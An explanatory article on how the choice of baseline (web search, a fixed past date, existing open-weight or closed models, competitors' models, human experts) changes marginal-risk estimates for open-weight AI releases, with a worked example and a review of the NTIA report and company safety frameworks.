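# Choosing the baseline for marginal-risk assessment of open-weight AI models

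## What is marginal risk, and why does it need a baseline?

The marginal risk of an AI model is the additional risk its release creates, given what attackers can already do. Developers and governments apply the idea mostly to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, because nobody can undo their release. To estimate marginal risk, an assessor first has to choose a baseline, which is what an attacker is assumed to have without the model, such as a search engine, existing open-weight models or an account with a commercial chatbot. Two assessors can run the same tests on the same model and still disagree about whether it is safe to publish because they chose different baselines.

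### Open-weight and closed models

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A model is closed if its developer keeps the weights on its own servers and people can use it only through a website or an API (an interface through which other software sends requests). It is open-weight if the developer puts the weights up for download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models released with their training data and code and no limits on use. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 fall between these extremes, at a level where anyone can download the weights. People often call such models "open source", though their developers usually don't release the training code or data.

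The practical difference is what the developer can do after release. Every request to a closed model passes through servers that the developer controls, so the developer can watch for abuse, filter answers, shut an account, fix a flaw for all users at once or withdraw the model. These controls sometimes fail. Users find prompts that get round a model's refusals (jailbreaks), and researchers have removed refusals through the fine-tuning services that some developers sell. The developer of an open-weight model receives no data from downloaded copies. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists three places where people run these models: their own hardware, general cloud services, and companies that specialise in hosting models. The specialist hosts know which models their customers use, but the developer finds out only if the host cooperates.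 A ban doesn't stop someone who already has the file from running the model.

The developer also cannot recall the weights once they are released. A platform such as Hugging Face can delete its copy, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as a significant barrier for casual misusers, but anyone who saved the weights can keep using them or upload them elsewhere. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA models to researchers who accepted a non-commercial licence, and by early March the weights had leaked. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, notes that the French developer Mistral AI published its Mixtral 8x7b model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no single party controls it. Users can also remove the refusals that a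 developer trained into a model by training it further. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that one skilled team can do this and re-release the result for people who could not have done it themselves. It also notes that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any later date but cannot reverse an open release.

### Absolute risk, marginal risk and uplift

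Risk managers usually describe a risk by how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The absolute risk of a release is the total risk once the model is out, whatever caused it. Marginal risk is a difference between two such quantities:

> marginal risk of release *M* for attacker *a* against baseline *B* = *R*(*a*, *B* with *M*) − *R*(*a*, *B*)

Here *M* is the model the developer may publish, and *a* is a type of attacker with particular skills, money and aims. *B* is everything the assessor assumes this attacker has without the release, such as tools, other models and know-how. *R*(*a*, *B*) is the expected harm from this attacker with only *B*, measured for instance in deaths or dollars per year. *R*(*a*, *B* with *M*) is the expected harm once the attacker also has *M*.

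Suppose a bicycle thief works a street with ten locked bicycles. The thief can steal none with bare hands, three a night with a hacksaw, and eight with bolt cutters. Now a shop on the street starts to sell bolt cutters. The shop adds eight thefts a night if the baseline is bare hands, five if it is a hacksaw, and none if a shop across the road already sells the same cutters at the same price. In every case, the street loses eight bicycles once the thief has cutters. We therefore need to know what the thief had before to judge whether a claim that the new shop "adds no thefts" is reassuring or alarming. The answer also depends on the thief's skill, since a thief who can already pick all ten locks gains nothing from bolt cutters, whichever shop opened first.

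Marginal risk also has to be expressed as an absolute difference, because a percentage can mislead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Analysts often estimate the baseline risk first. In the procedure from *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), they use historical frequencies, case studies and expert review to estimate the risk of a scenario in which nobody uses a language model. They then estimate the risk of the same scenario with language models and take the difference.

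Uplift, a narrower quantity, is how much a model improves an attacker's performance over a stated baseline. Researchers measure it by giving some participants the model and others only the baseline tools, then comparing how well the two groups do on a task. In studies of cyberattacks and of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, the baseline is typically what people can find by searching the internet, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

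Marginal risk depends on more than uplift, though writers often treat the two as the same thing. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that studies of marginal risk are often called "uplift studies". To estimate harm from a better score on a task, an assessor also needs to know how many people would try to cause harm, what else stands in their way and how defenders would respond. Kapoor and colleagues make this point about biological weapons. They cite two early studies in which language models gave no significant advantage over the internet in finding the relevant information, and add that information may not be the main obstacle to an attack. If it is not, even a large uplift in finding information would add little risk.

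### How the idea entered AI policy

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that told the Commerce Department to report on the risks and benefits of models with widely available weights. Other proposals at the time would have required licences for powerful models or made developers liable for downstream harm. Open-weight developers would have found such rules especially hard to meet because they cannot control what users do. In December 2023 *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, called marginal risk "the critical question" for anyone who wanted to restrict open models, and described the evidence for it as quite limited.

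The term "marginal risk" has been ambiguous from the start, because the brief defined it as risk relative to closed models or to pre-existing technologies. These two baselines can lead to different answers, as in the example of the two shops.

In February 2024 Kapoor and Bommasani, with 23 co-authors from universities, companies and civil society, turned the idea into a procedure. They borrowed from threat modelling in computer security and set out six steps for analysing any one kind of misuse:

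1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. A lone hacker and a state agency use different methods.
2. Describe how much of this misuse already happens without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist, both technical (spam filters) and legal (laws against distributing abuse material).
4. Give evidence of what open models add to that picture.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt to the addition, perhaps with the help of the same models.
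6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for example about how fast models will improve or get cheaper to run.

Steps 2 and 3 amount to an estimate of *R*(*a*, *B*), the term that people who warn about a new technology are most likely to omit. Step 4 gives the difference. The framework allows more than one reference point, including a hypothetical one. For example, an assessor may ask what risk open release adds compared with releasing the same model through an API, but must then examine how well the API's safeguards work.

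They tried the procedure on two cases, with opposite results. The first was the automated search for software vulnerabilities. Attackers had long used fuzzers, programs that feed software odd inputs to make it fail, and defenders used the same tools to find and patch vulnerabilities. The researchers knew of no malicious users who had succeeded at this with open models. It was also unclear whether a closed model would have stopped such users, because a request to find a bug looks the same from an attacker as from a maintainer. When the researchers gave ChatGPT and the open-weight Llama 2 the same flawed code, both found the flaw. The researchers judged the marginal risk to be low.

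The second case was sexual imagery of real people made without their consent. Here, too, older tools existed, from Photoshop to a Telegram bot that had produced more than 100,000 such images. But users could fine-tune an open image model to depict a specific person, and once somebody shared the tuned model, people with no skill could use it on a laptop or even a phone. There were already documented victims. The authors called this marginal risk considerable and said that defending against it would be hard.

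The low figure for vulnerability detection reflects conditions when it was made. It rested on explicit assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically. By 2026, according to Tse and colleagues, dual-use risks were serious enough that vetted security partners tested GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, in controlled settings before its full weights were released.

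### What the misuse studies had measured

Kapoor and colleagues then used the six steps to grade seven existing studies, one for each kind of misuse commonly cited as a risk of open models. They gave only one study full marks on step 4, the evidence of marginal risk.

| Misuse | Evidence of marginal risk | The graders' reason |
|---|---|---|
| Spear-phishing (personalised scam emails) | Absent | No analysis of whether open models help emails past existing filters |
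| Malware | Absent | No comparison with the internet or with closed models |
| Disinformation | Absent | Shows cheaper writing, but ignores the cost of distribution and whether the content works |
| Biological weapons | Absent | No comparison with information already on the internet |
| Voice-cloning scams | Partial | Discusses openness, with minimal comparison to closed models or other tools |
| Non-consensual intimate imagery | Partial | Links growth to open models, with no comparison to closed models or Photoshop |
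| Child sexual abuse material | Clear | Traces most computer-generated material to the open Stable Diffusion models |

The authors found the analysis across all six steps incomplete in six of the seven studies. An "absent" in the table means that a study did not make the comparison, and several of the studies did not set out to make it. The grades therefore do not show that the marginal risk was low. The authors likewise say that the studies are not necessarily flawed, but that on their own they are insufficient evidence that open models increase the risk to society. Whether this missing evidence should count for or against release depends on who has the burden of proof, which the framework does not settle.

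Some readers took "marginal risk" to mean a minor risk and objected that victims of AI-assisted fraud would disagree. The authors replied that they meant risk compared with closed models and other technology such as the internet, not a small risk, and that they too wanted it assessed proactively. In the formula, marginal risk can be as large as the whole risk if the attacker could do nothing without the model.

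They also acknowledged that their procedure provides no way to weigh the added risk of a release against its added benefits or against the downsides of not releasing, and that it covers only threats somebody has already thought of.

### The NTIA report of July 2024

NTIA, which wrote the report the executive order had asked for, invited public comment in the same month the Kapoor paper appeared and received 332 responses. Commenters generally accepted marginal risk as the right frame, among them Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla and the Center for Democracy & Technology. The agency adopted it to avoid rules that were stricter for open models than for other systems with a similar balance of benefit and risk.

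NTIA counted a risk of open-weight models as marginal only if it was greater than the risk from comparable closed models, greater than the risk from smaller AI models and from technologies such as search engines, and added by future models beyond the risk from open-weight models already released. Each condition uses a different baseline, and a risk had to meet all three, so the toughest baseline decided the outcome. A model that posed far more risk than web search would still have no marginal risk in this sense if an equally capable open-weight model was already available. However, NTIA cautioned that the existence of other, equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model.

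The agency then found that it could not quantify marginal risk. Researchers mostly study models that are already public. Their results help establish a baseline but don't show what a future release would add, so the evidence that would justify withholding a model might arrive only after its release, which is too late for open weights. NTIA wrote that quantifying the marginal risks and benefits would be "extremely difficult" even with a perfect forecast of a model's abilities.

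It concluded that the evidence was insufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended monitoring instead. The government should collect evidence, evaluate it against thresholds set beforehand, and keep the option of limiting access. One proposed warning sign was the performance of the best closed models, since open ones were likely to match it within months or years. Several commenters estimated the lag at six to 18 months. Government practice has not clearly followed that advice. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, wrote in August that a new voluntary federal safety review apparently leaves out open-weight models.

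Measurement has also moved slowly. Tse and colleagues report that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing tools and closed models. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed how developers had tested 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all of the criteria the paper proposed for such models, and most met none. Developers who do make comparisons disagree on the baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists human performance, earlier states of the world, a company's own previous model and competitors' models as baselines that companies use for what they all call marginal risk.

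## Which baselines can be chosen, and how does each change the result?

Possible baselines for a new open-weight model include web search, other AI models and human experts. An invented example shows how much the choice can change the result.

### One release measured four ways

Suppose attackers attempt a difficult, multi-step task, with all numbers here made up. They succeed in 4% of attempts with only web search and 20% with the best existing open-weight model. They succeed in 22% with a closed model as served, with its refusals, monitoring and bans in force, and in 40% with the same model without those safeguards. A developer now wants to publish the weights of a new model that would let attackers succeed in 24% of attempts.

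If attackers always use the single tool that works best for them, the result depends on what they already have:

| What the attacker already has | Success without the release | Success with the release | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 4% | 24% | 20 points |
| Search and existing open-weight models | 20% | 24% | 4 points |
| The same, plus the closed model as served | 22% | 24% | 2 points |
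| The same, plus the closed model without safeguards | 40% | 40% | 0 points |

In the last row, the new model is 16 points worse than the attacker's best tool. The release adds zero rather than minus 16 because the attacker can ignore the new model. All four answers are correct, so the developer and a critic could both be truthful if the developer said the model adds nothing to what attackers can do and the critic said it makes them six times as likely to succeed.

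These figures measure uplift, not risk, which also depends on how many attacks are attempted. If attackers make 50 attempts a year and the release changes nothing else, it adds ten, two, one or no successful attacks a year, depending on the baseline.

The result also depends on the assumption that attackers use one tool at a time. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out that two models with different strengths may enable more harm together than either does alone. If attackers in the example could reach 30% by using the old open-weight model for some steps and the new one for others, the release would add ten percentage points over existing open-weight models instead of four.

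### Seven baselines and the questions they answer

| Baseline | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Web search and textbooks | How much does the model help someone who would otherwise use no AI? |
| Technology frozen at a past date | How much more can an attacker do than in that year? |
| Existing open-weight models | Can the attacker already download something as good? |
| Open-weight models plus closed models | Can the attacker already use something as good, by any route? |
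| A competitor's model | Could an attacker get the same help from that company? |
| The developer's previous model | What has changed since the last version? |
| Human experts | Can the model replace a specialist the attacker would have to recruit? |

Web search is the usual baseline in uplift studies, and it works well for identifying models that only repeat public knowledge. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of an open model that provides biological information anyone can read on Wikipedia. But "internet access" no longer clearly means working without AI, because search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results. An assessor using this baseline has to say whether the comparison group may read those summaries.

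Fixing the baseline at a past date avoids that problem, but the choice of date matters. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes an OpenAI threshold that refers to "tools available in 2021" and a Google DeepMind one that refers to a "baseline without generative AI", with no date. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so a 2023 baseline includes chatbots but a 2021 baseline does not. This may make little difference for some tasks. The 2023 chatbots used in the early biological weapons studies gave no significant advantage, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. They may have helped more with other tasks, such as writing convincing scam emails.

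An existing open-weight model is a closer match to the new release, since attackers can remove the refusals from either one and nobody can recall either one. This comparison is also the easiest to check, because an assessor can download the existing model's weights and run the same tests on both. Tse and colleagues conclude that a release adds minimal risk if it only replicates abilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. But a published model that needs a rack of expensive chips isn't very accessible to someone with a laptop, so a smaller model with the same score could still add risk.

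Adding closed models to the baseline makes it more complete, since many attackers would simply sign up for a chatbot. The assessor then has to decide which version of the closed model to count. In the example, this choice determines whether the result is two points or zero. If the assessor counts the closed model's full capability and ignores its safeguards, the result will be zero for almost any open-weight release, because the best open-weight models usually trail the best closed ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the gap in February at less than a year on prominent benchmarks. Since nearly every release would get the same result, the assessor would learn little about any particular one.

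The comparison with closed models can still help an assessor decide how closely to examine a release. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive testing, with outside audits and continued monitoring, for open-weight models that exceed the closed frontier. They recommend standard evaluations for models that match it and lighter checks for models well below it, so even a model that adds nothing over the closed frontier gets tested.

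A narrower baseline is a single competitor's model, which developers mostly use to decide how strong their own safeguards need to be. They reason that strict safeguards achieve little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. The comparison is hard to make well when the competitor's model is closed. Williams and colleagues note that a company may have to rely on what its competitor has published, which may be based on different tests or exaggerate the model's performance. Outsiders may also be unable to see some of the competitor's safeguards. If a company overrates the competitor's capability or underrates its safeguards, it will wrongly conclude that it can relax its own. Developers have trouble assessing even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stronger protections before it had determined whether the model had passed the threshold that required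 them.

The developer's previous model is much easier to test, and the comparison shows what a new version has changed. The UK's AI Security Institute made this comparison in 2024 when it evaluated an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Tse and colleagues propose a related practice of re-testing the affected parts of a model after any material change to its training, architecture, tools or form of release. However, attackers are not limited to one company's products. If the developer in the example had an earlier model that reached 15%, it would report a gain of nine points, though attackers who already use the 20% model would gain only four. This baseline can also understate the risk. A developer whose previous model was closed might report a gain of only one point while giving attackers weights they never had before.

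Comparing a model with human experts is more useful for judging its absolute capability than for estimating what its release adds, because most attackers don't have access to an expert. A model that scores slightly below a trained virologist may help a novice a lot without helping the virologist.

Real test results can also support different conclusions depending on the baseline. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested it partly on troubleshooting and practical biology knowledge that textbooks leave out. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model. Two open-weight models from Chinese developers, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, performed comparably. The best models on the test, open and closed, came within five points of OpenAI's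 estimate of human expert performance. Compared with the other models, gpt-oss-120b added little or nothing on this test, but the whole group looks highly capable when the baseline is expert performance. None of these comparisons shows how well a person with only a search engine would have done.

### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

Most of these options fall into two groups. The workshop paper *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025; also cited as *Marginal Risk Relative to What?*) separates baselines by whether they include modern AI. A pre-AI baseline excludes it, for instance by assuming that attackers have only 2023 technology. A post-AI baseline includes "the most risk-enabling models already available". Web search and frozen technology are pre-AI baselines, while existing open-weight, closed and competitors' models are post-AI. The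 developer's previous model and human experts fit neither definition well.

A pre-AI baseline stays the same for every new model, whereas a post-AI baseline rises whenever a stronger model becomes available. In the example, the pre-AI answer is 20 points, but the post-AI answer could be four, two or zero, depending on what "available" means. Readers therefore cannot interpret a result if the assessor reports only that the baseline was post-AI. Alaga and Chen reviewed AI developers' safety policies and found that the policies do not consistently specify even which of the two kinds of baseline they use.

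The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, makes a similar distinction in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks*. Developers using what it calls "static historical standards" set risk thresholds at one point in time, such as 2023, and never adjust them. Those using "marginal risk assessments" consider what a model adds to everything already possible.

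The two works use "marginal risk" differently. Alaga and Chen use it for a comparison with either kind of baseline. The Forum contrasts it with static standards, so in that passage it means only risk over a moving baseline. Elsewhere in the same report, the Forum describes a model with heightened marginal risk as more than a similarly effective alternative to existing tools, such as search engines. A statement that a model "poses no marginal risk" could therefore mean that it adds no risk beyond that of search engines, or beyond that of the most dangerous model released so far.

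### The case for a moving baseline

The main argument for a moving baseline is that it measures what a decision would change. Once a model that gives attackers a 20% success rate is on the internet, the developer of a new model cannot undo that. Withholding the new model would prevent at most the extra four points, and it would deny researchers, small companies and people who defend computer systems a better tool. The *International AI Safety Report* makes the related point that attention to marginal risk helps keep interventions proportional to the risk posed.

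A fixed baseline can give odd results when used to decide on a single release. Suppose another developer wants to publish a weaker model that gives attackers a 15% success rate. A strict limit based on the fixed baseline might block it, because that rate is 11 points above web search. But attackers who can already get 20% from a free model have no reason to switch, so blocking the weaker model would protect almost nobody.

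Threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI, which the Frontier Model Forum counts as a weakness of static standards. Suppose attackers in the example succeeded 1% of the time in the baseline year, and better public hacking tools have since raised the rate without AI to 4%. An assessor who still subtracts 1% would attribute 23 points to the new model, though three of them came from the hacking tools. Defences change too. If software companies patch faster than they did in 2023, a comparison with that year's attackers and defenders is out of date.

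A frozen baseline also becomes harder to test against. To run an uplift study against 2021 technology, researchers would need participants willing to work without tools they now use every day, and a version of the internet that nobody can fully reconstruct. They could reuse old results, but the participants and tasks may not match those in a new study.

The Forum adds that static standards could put a developer at a disadvantage if its rivals use weaker safeguards, and that developers might be unable to keep to them without industry-wide or international rules. This argument is more about competition than about risk, and it comes from a body whose members would have to meet the standards. It still bears on risk, because a standard would soon stop protecting people if careful developers abandoned it under pressure.

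### The case for a fixed baseline

Supporters of a fixed baseline can accept some of this, because an assessor can leave AI out of the comparison without freezing everything else. Under Google DeepMind's phrase "baseline without generative AI", an assessor could update everything else, including hacking tools, laboratory equipment and defences. That would correct the three misattributed points in the example, but it would be no easier to find a comparison group that can work without AI.

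The strongest reason to use a fixed baseline is that other companies cannot loosen it. Suppose that a week before the release in the example, a careless competitor publishes a model with which attackers succeed 30% of the time. The new release's contribution falls from four points to zero when measured against existing open-weight models, but stays at 20 when measured against web search. The moving baseline makes the release look safer even though the model is unchanged and the world has become more dangerous. The Forum itself acknowledges that irresponsible actors could shift the baseline for everyone in this way. The shift is permanent because nobody can recall open weights.

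A fixed baseline also keeps results comparable over time. If the baseline moves and two developers report four-point increases a year apart, a reader cannot tell from those figures whether attackers still score near 20% or have reached 60%. Scores measured against the same starting point would show the difference. A moving baseline also allows what the Forum calls "risk creep", in which total risk grows gradually while every release looks acceptable on its own.

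Other industries offer some support for stable standards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that under US aviation rules, failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The limit doesn't rise when another manufacturer's planes crash. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

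The best-known moving baseline outside AI works in the opposite direction. European transport regulators use the GAMAB principle, from the French for "globally at least as good", which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art, so the requirement becomes stricter as the state of the art becomes safer. A post-AI baseline consists of the most risk-enabling models available, so it becomes more permissive as models become more dangerous. A new train also often replaces an old one, whereas earlier open-weight models remain available after a new one is released. Williams and colleagues find a closer parallel in biosecurity, where one more laboratory working on a virus that many already hold may add relatively little risk. But those laboratories work under stringent oversight that AI developers do not have.

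Critics also doubt that withholding a model makes as little difference as the moving baseline suggests. Williams and colleagues list three conditions that must hold before a company can lower its safeguards to a competitor's level without increasing misuse, assuming the two models are equally capable. Attackers must know about the competitor's riskier model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. The same reasoning applies to a release. In the example, the answer is zero only if attackers know how to strip the safeguards from the closed model. For an attacker who doesn't, the release adds at least two points.

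### What remains in dispute

A defender of the moving baseline can reasonably reply to this last criticism that an assessor should include only the tools that the attacker in question knows about and can use, and should test them in combination. Doing this properly takes more resources, but the baseline is still a moving one.

The objection about the careless competitor would remain even with perfect information, because once the 30% model is out, the new release adds no risk when measured against the moving baseline. Defenders of the moving baseline would say this result is correct because withholding the new model at that point would save nobody, and they are right for one developer making one decision.

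*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* considers whether a company's baseline should include models it expects competitors to release, as well as those they have already released. If every company included expected releases, each might behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to. The prediction that "someone else will publish it anyway" would then be partly self-fulfilling, which weakens the argument for relying on it. Models that are already downloadable are a much firmer baseline than models a competitor may publish next year.

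A developer's marginal risk can be small even when the total risk is very large, so a small marginal risk is not evidence that the overall situation is safe. One argument in the discussion under *marginal risk is bs*, a 2026 LessWrong post, is that with only three to ten frontier developers, the marginal risk from one of them should be no more than about ten times smaller than the total. A reply gives a counterexample of three developers with independent risks of 80% each. If those are chances of causing the same disaster, the chance that at least one developer causes it is 99.2%. If any one of them were removed, it would still be 96%, so each adds only 3.2 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total. The discussion concerns building frontier AI in general, and nobody has shown that the risks of open-weight releases are anywhere near this high.

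Much of the disagreement comes from using one figure for two decisions. A developer deciding whether to publish a particular model needs to know what publication would change, so a moving baseline is the better guide. A government needs a fixed baseline to decide whether attackers have become too capable, and whether to pay for stronger defences or impose common rules. An assessor can report both. In the example, the new release takes attackers 20 points above web search. An existing open-weight model already provided 16 of those points, and the release adds the other four.

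Alaga and Chen recommend that developers say which kind of baseline they use, be more transparent about the factors behind their risk estimates, and be ready to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. The Frontier Model Forum considers the choice of baseline an open question that would benefit from a common industry approach. One option it mentions is for developers to commit to safety standards at least as strict as those currently prevailing, and to share enough information about their safeguards for others to compare them. This commitment would keep any one company from falling below the rest, but the prevailing standard could still fall if several companies relaxed their safeguards together.

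## Which baselines do company policies and laws prescribe?

Since 2023, AI companies have published safety frameworks that list the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards they will apply to a model that has them. A company may need a baseline both to decide whether a model is dangerous and to decide how strong its safeguards should be. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI use a fixed baseline to classify at least some capabilities, but also consider other companies' models when choosing safeguards. California and the EU regulate what these frameworks must contain but leave most of the choice of baseline to the company.

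### The wording of six frameworks

Several frameworks changed in 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and Anthropic still listed that version as current on December 2. In April Meta replaced its 2025 framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was working on a new version. OpenAI was still applying the framework on September 1, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. For Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon, the wording below comes from 2025 documents quoted by Williams and colleagues and by METR.

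| Company and version | Comparison used to classify a model or a threat | Role of other companies' models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Tools available in 2021, for known biological and chemical threats | May justify weaker safeguards, on four conditions |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The best AI models of 2023, for novel biological and chemical weapons | May help justify going ahead, with extra reporting and approval |
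| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A world without generative AI, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | May justify weaker protection against theft |
| Meta, April 2026 | A world without general-purpose AI, for deciding which threats to cover | Provide context, and affect one test in the top risk level |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Currently available tools and information | Open-weight models count as available tools |
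| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | Unclear whether they count as tools |

OpenAI's 2021 baseline applies to the "High" threshold, which a model reaches if it gives novices (anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant field) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and EU rules, uses the same comparison to mark the start of the second of its three tiers for these threats. In the lowest tier, a model offers little advantage over search engines and public information, or gives minor help to experts.

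Anthropic combines a fixed date with a comparison to human experts. A model reaches the company's threshold for novel weapons if it lets a well-resourced team do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. Such a team might have millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes. In a footnote, Anthropic illustrates "otherwise" with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Without this date, the threshold could become harder to reach over time, because a team that already had a capable model might no longer need the specialist. Anthropic gives no such date for its lower threshold, which covers helping people with basic technical training make known weapons.

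Google DeepMind's threshold is unusual because it refers to harm as well as uplift. A model reaches it if the uplift it gives attackers with low to medium resources leads to additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Because the threshold concerns marginal risk, a capability test alone cannot show whether a model has reached it.

Anthropic's 2023 baseline includes chatbots and OpenAI's 2021 baseline does not, so a model could give substantial help compared with OpenAI's baseline but less compared with Anthropic's, even if both companies tested the same attackers on the same task.

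Microsoft uses a moving baseline. After testing a model's capabilities, it considers the uplift over what is "currently available", expressly including open-weight models. In the earlier example, it would credit the new release with four percentage points of uplift, or less if closed models also count as available. Amazon's baseline is ambiguous. Amazon asks whether a model provides material uplift beyond public research or existing tools, and the only tool it names is internet search. The release adds 20 points if "existing tools" means search engines and similar technology, but only four if the phrase also covers downloadable models. Williams and colleagues conclude only that Amazon's baseline might include other models.

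### How Meta moved away from "uniquely enable"

Meta's 2025 framework had the most demanding test of the six. A model reached the "critical" level only if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, which Meta defined as a scenario that "would not occur without this particular model". Once two equally capable models are available, neither can meet this definition, because the scenario could occur with the other model. In the example, the release that raises attackers' success from 20% to 24% would almost certainly not reach the critical level, since attackers can already succeed without it. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applied the definition.

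In the 2026 version, Meta instead asks mainly whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, a test that several models can each meet. If a model's release could contribute that much, the model is at the "high" level, and Meta promises to deploy it only with safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". Reducing the risk that far is difficult with an open-weight release, because users can remove the model's refusals and Meta cannot monitor their copies.

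The 2026 wording keeps "uniquely enable" as one way for a release to reach the critical level, if Meta cannot mitigate the risk in its planned deployment. The phrase matters much less than before, because a model that does not meet this test can still be at the high level and need safeguards before release. Meta would therefore find it hard to justify an open-weight release just by pointing to a similar model already online.

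The new framework also uses two comparisons for different purposes. It uses a pre-AI baseline to decide which catastrophic outcomes to cover. Meta includes only outcomes that are "net new", meaning that nobody can currently cause them at the described scale or cost using existing tools without general-purpose AI. Several of its cybersecurity scenarios use a similar baseline, such as an attack that costs far less than would be feasible without frontier AI. Meta also chooses a "reference class" of comparable models, both its own and other companies', tests them and publishes their results alongside those of the new model. Readers can use these results as a post-AI baseline, but the comparison is not the test for release.

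### When a competitor has weaker safeguards

A competitor clause allows a company to weaken its safeguards if another developer has a similarly capable model with weaker ones. Thirteen organisations had published a safety framework by October 2025. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) found that at least six of them, the companies in the table, referred to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. Some references were only implicit, such as Amazon's "existing tools", so the count does not mean that six companies had promised to match their rivals' safeguards.

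Only Anthropic and OpenAI explained why they wanted this option. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 policy that lowering its safeguards in such a case would add only a small amount of risk. OpenAI reasoned that another developer's carelessness would limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce the total risk.

OpenAI's version, from April 2025, is the most detailed. It applies if another frontier developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability and does not adopt comparable safeguards. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area of capability, on four conditions:

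1. OpenAI assesses that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. It publicly acknowledges that it is making the change.
3. It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.
4. It shares information to support that claim.

The second and fourth conditions would help outsiders notice the change and question it. The first leaves the most important judgement to OpenAI, which does not define a "meaningful" increase. The trigger also covers systems that another company has developed but not released. The public cannot use these systems, so attackers could gain a great deal if OpenAI relaxed its safeguards in response, and only the first condition protects against this.

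The third condition is easier to meet with a closed model than with an open-weight one. If the competitor has published an open-weight model, almost any closed model OpenAI serves would be more protective, because OpenAI can still monitor requests and ban users. If OpenAI wants to publish weights too, as it did with gpt-oss, attackers could remove the refusals from both models, so OpenAI's would need some protection that survives further training. Tse and colleagues describe filtering hazardous material out of the training data as one of the most durable options, although an attacker can still supply the missing information when using the model.

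Google DeepMind narrowed its clause during 2025. In February it wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. In September it removed that line but kept a provision on securing weights against theft. Under that provision, the company may adjust the recommended security if a model is not meaningfully more capable than publicly available models with weaker protection, or if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

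Anthropic has changed its position more than once. In 2023 it reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer bringing the world close to catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. The October 2024 version of its policy more broadly allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent measures and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

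The competitor clause was still in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), alongside a general commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks below acceptable levels. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not implement adequate safeguards in time. Anthropic now describes its old commitment as made regardless of whether other developers would do the same, but this description omits the competitor clause.

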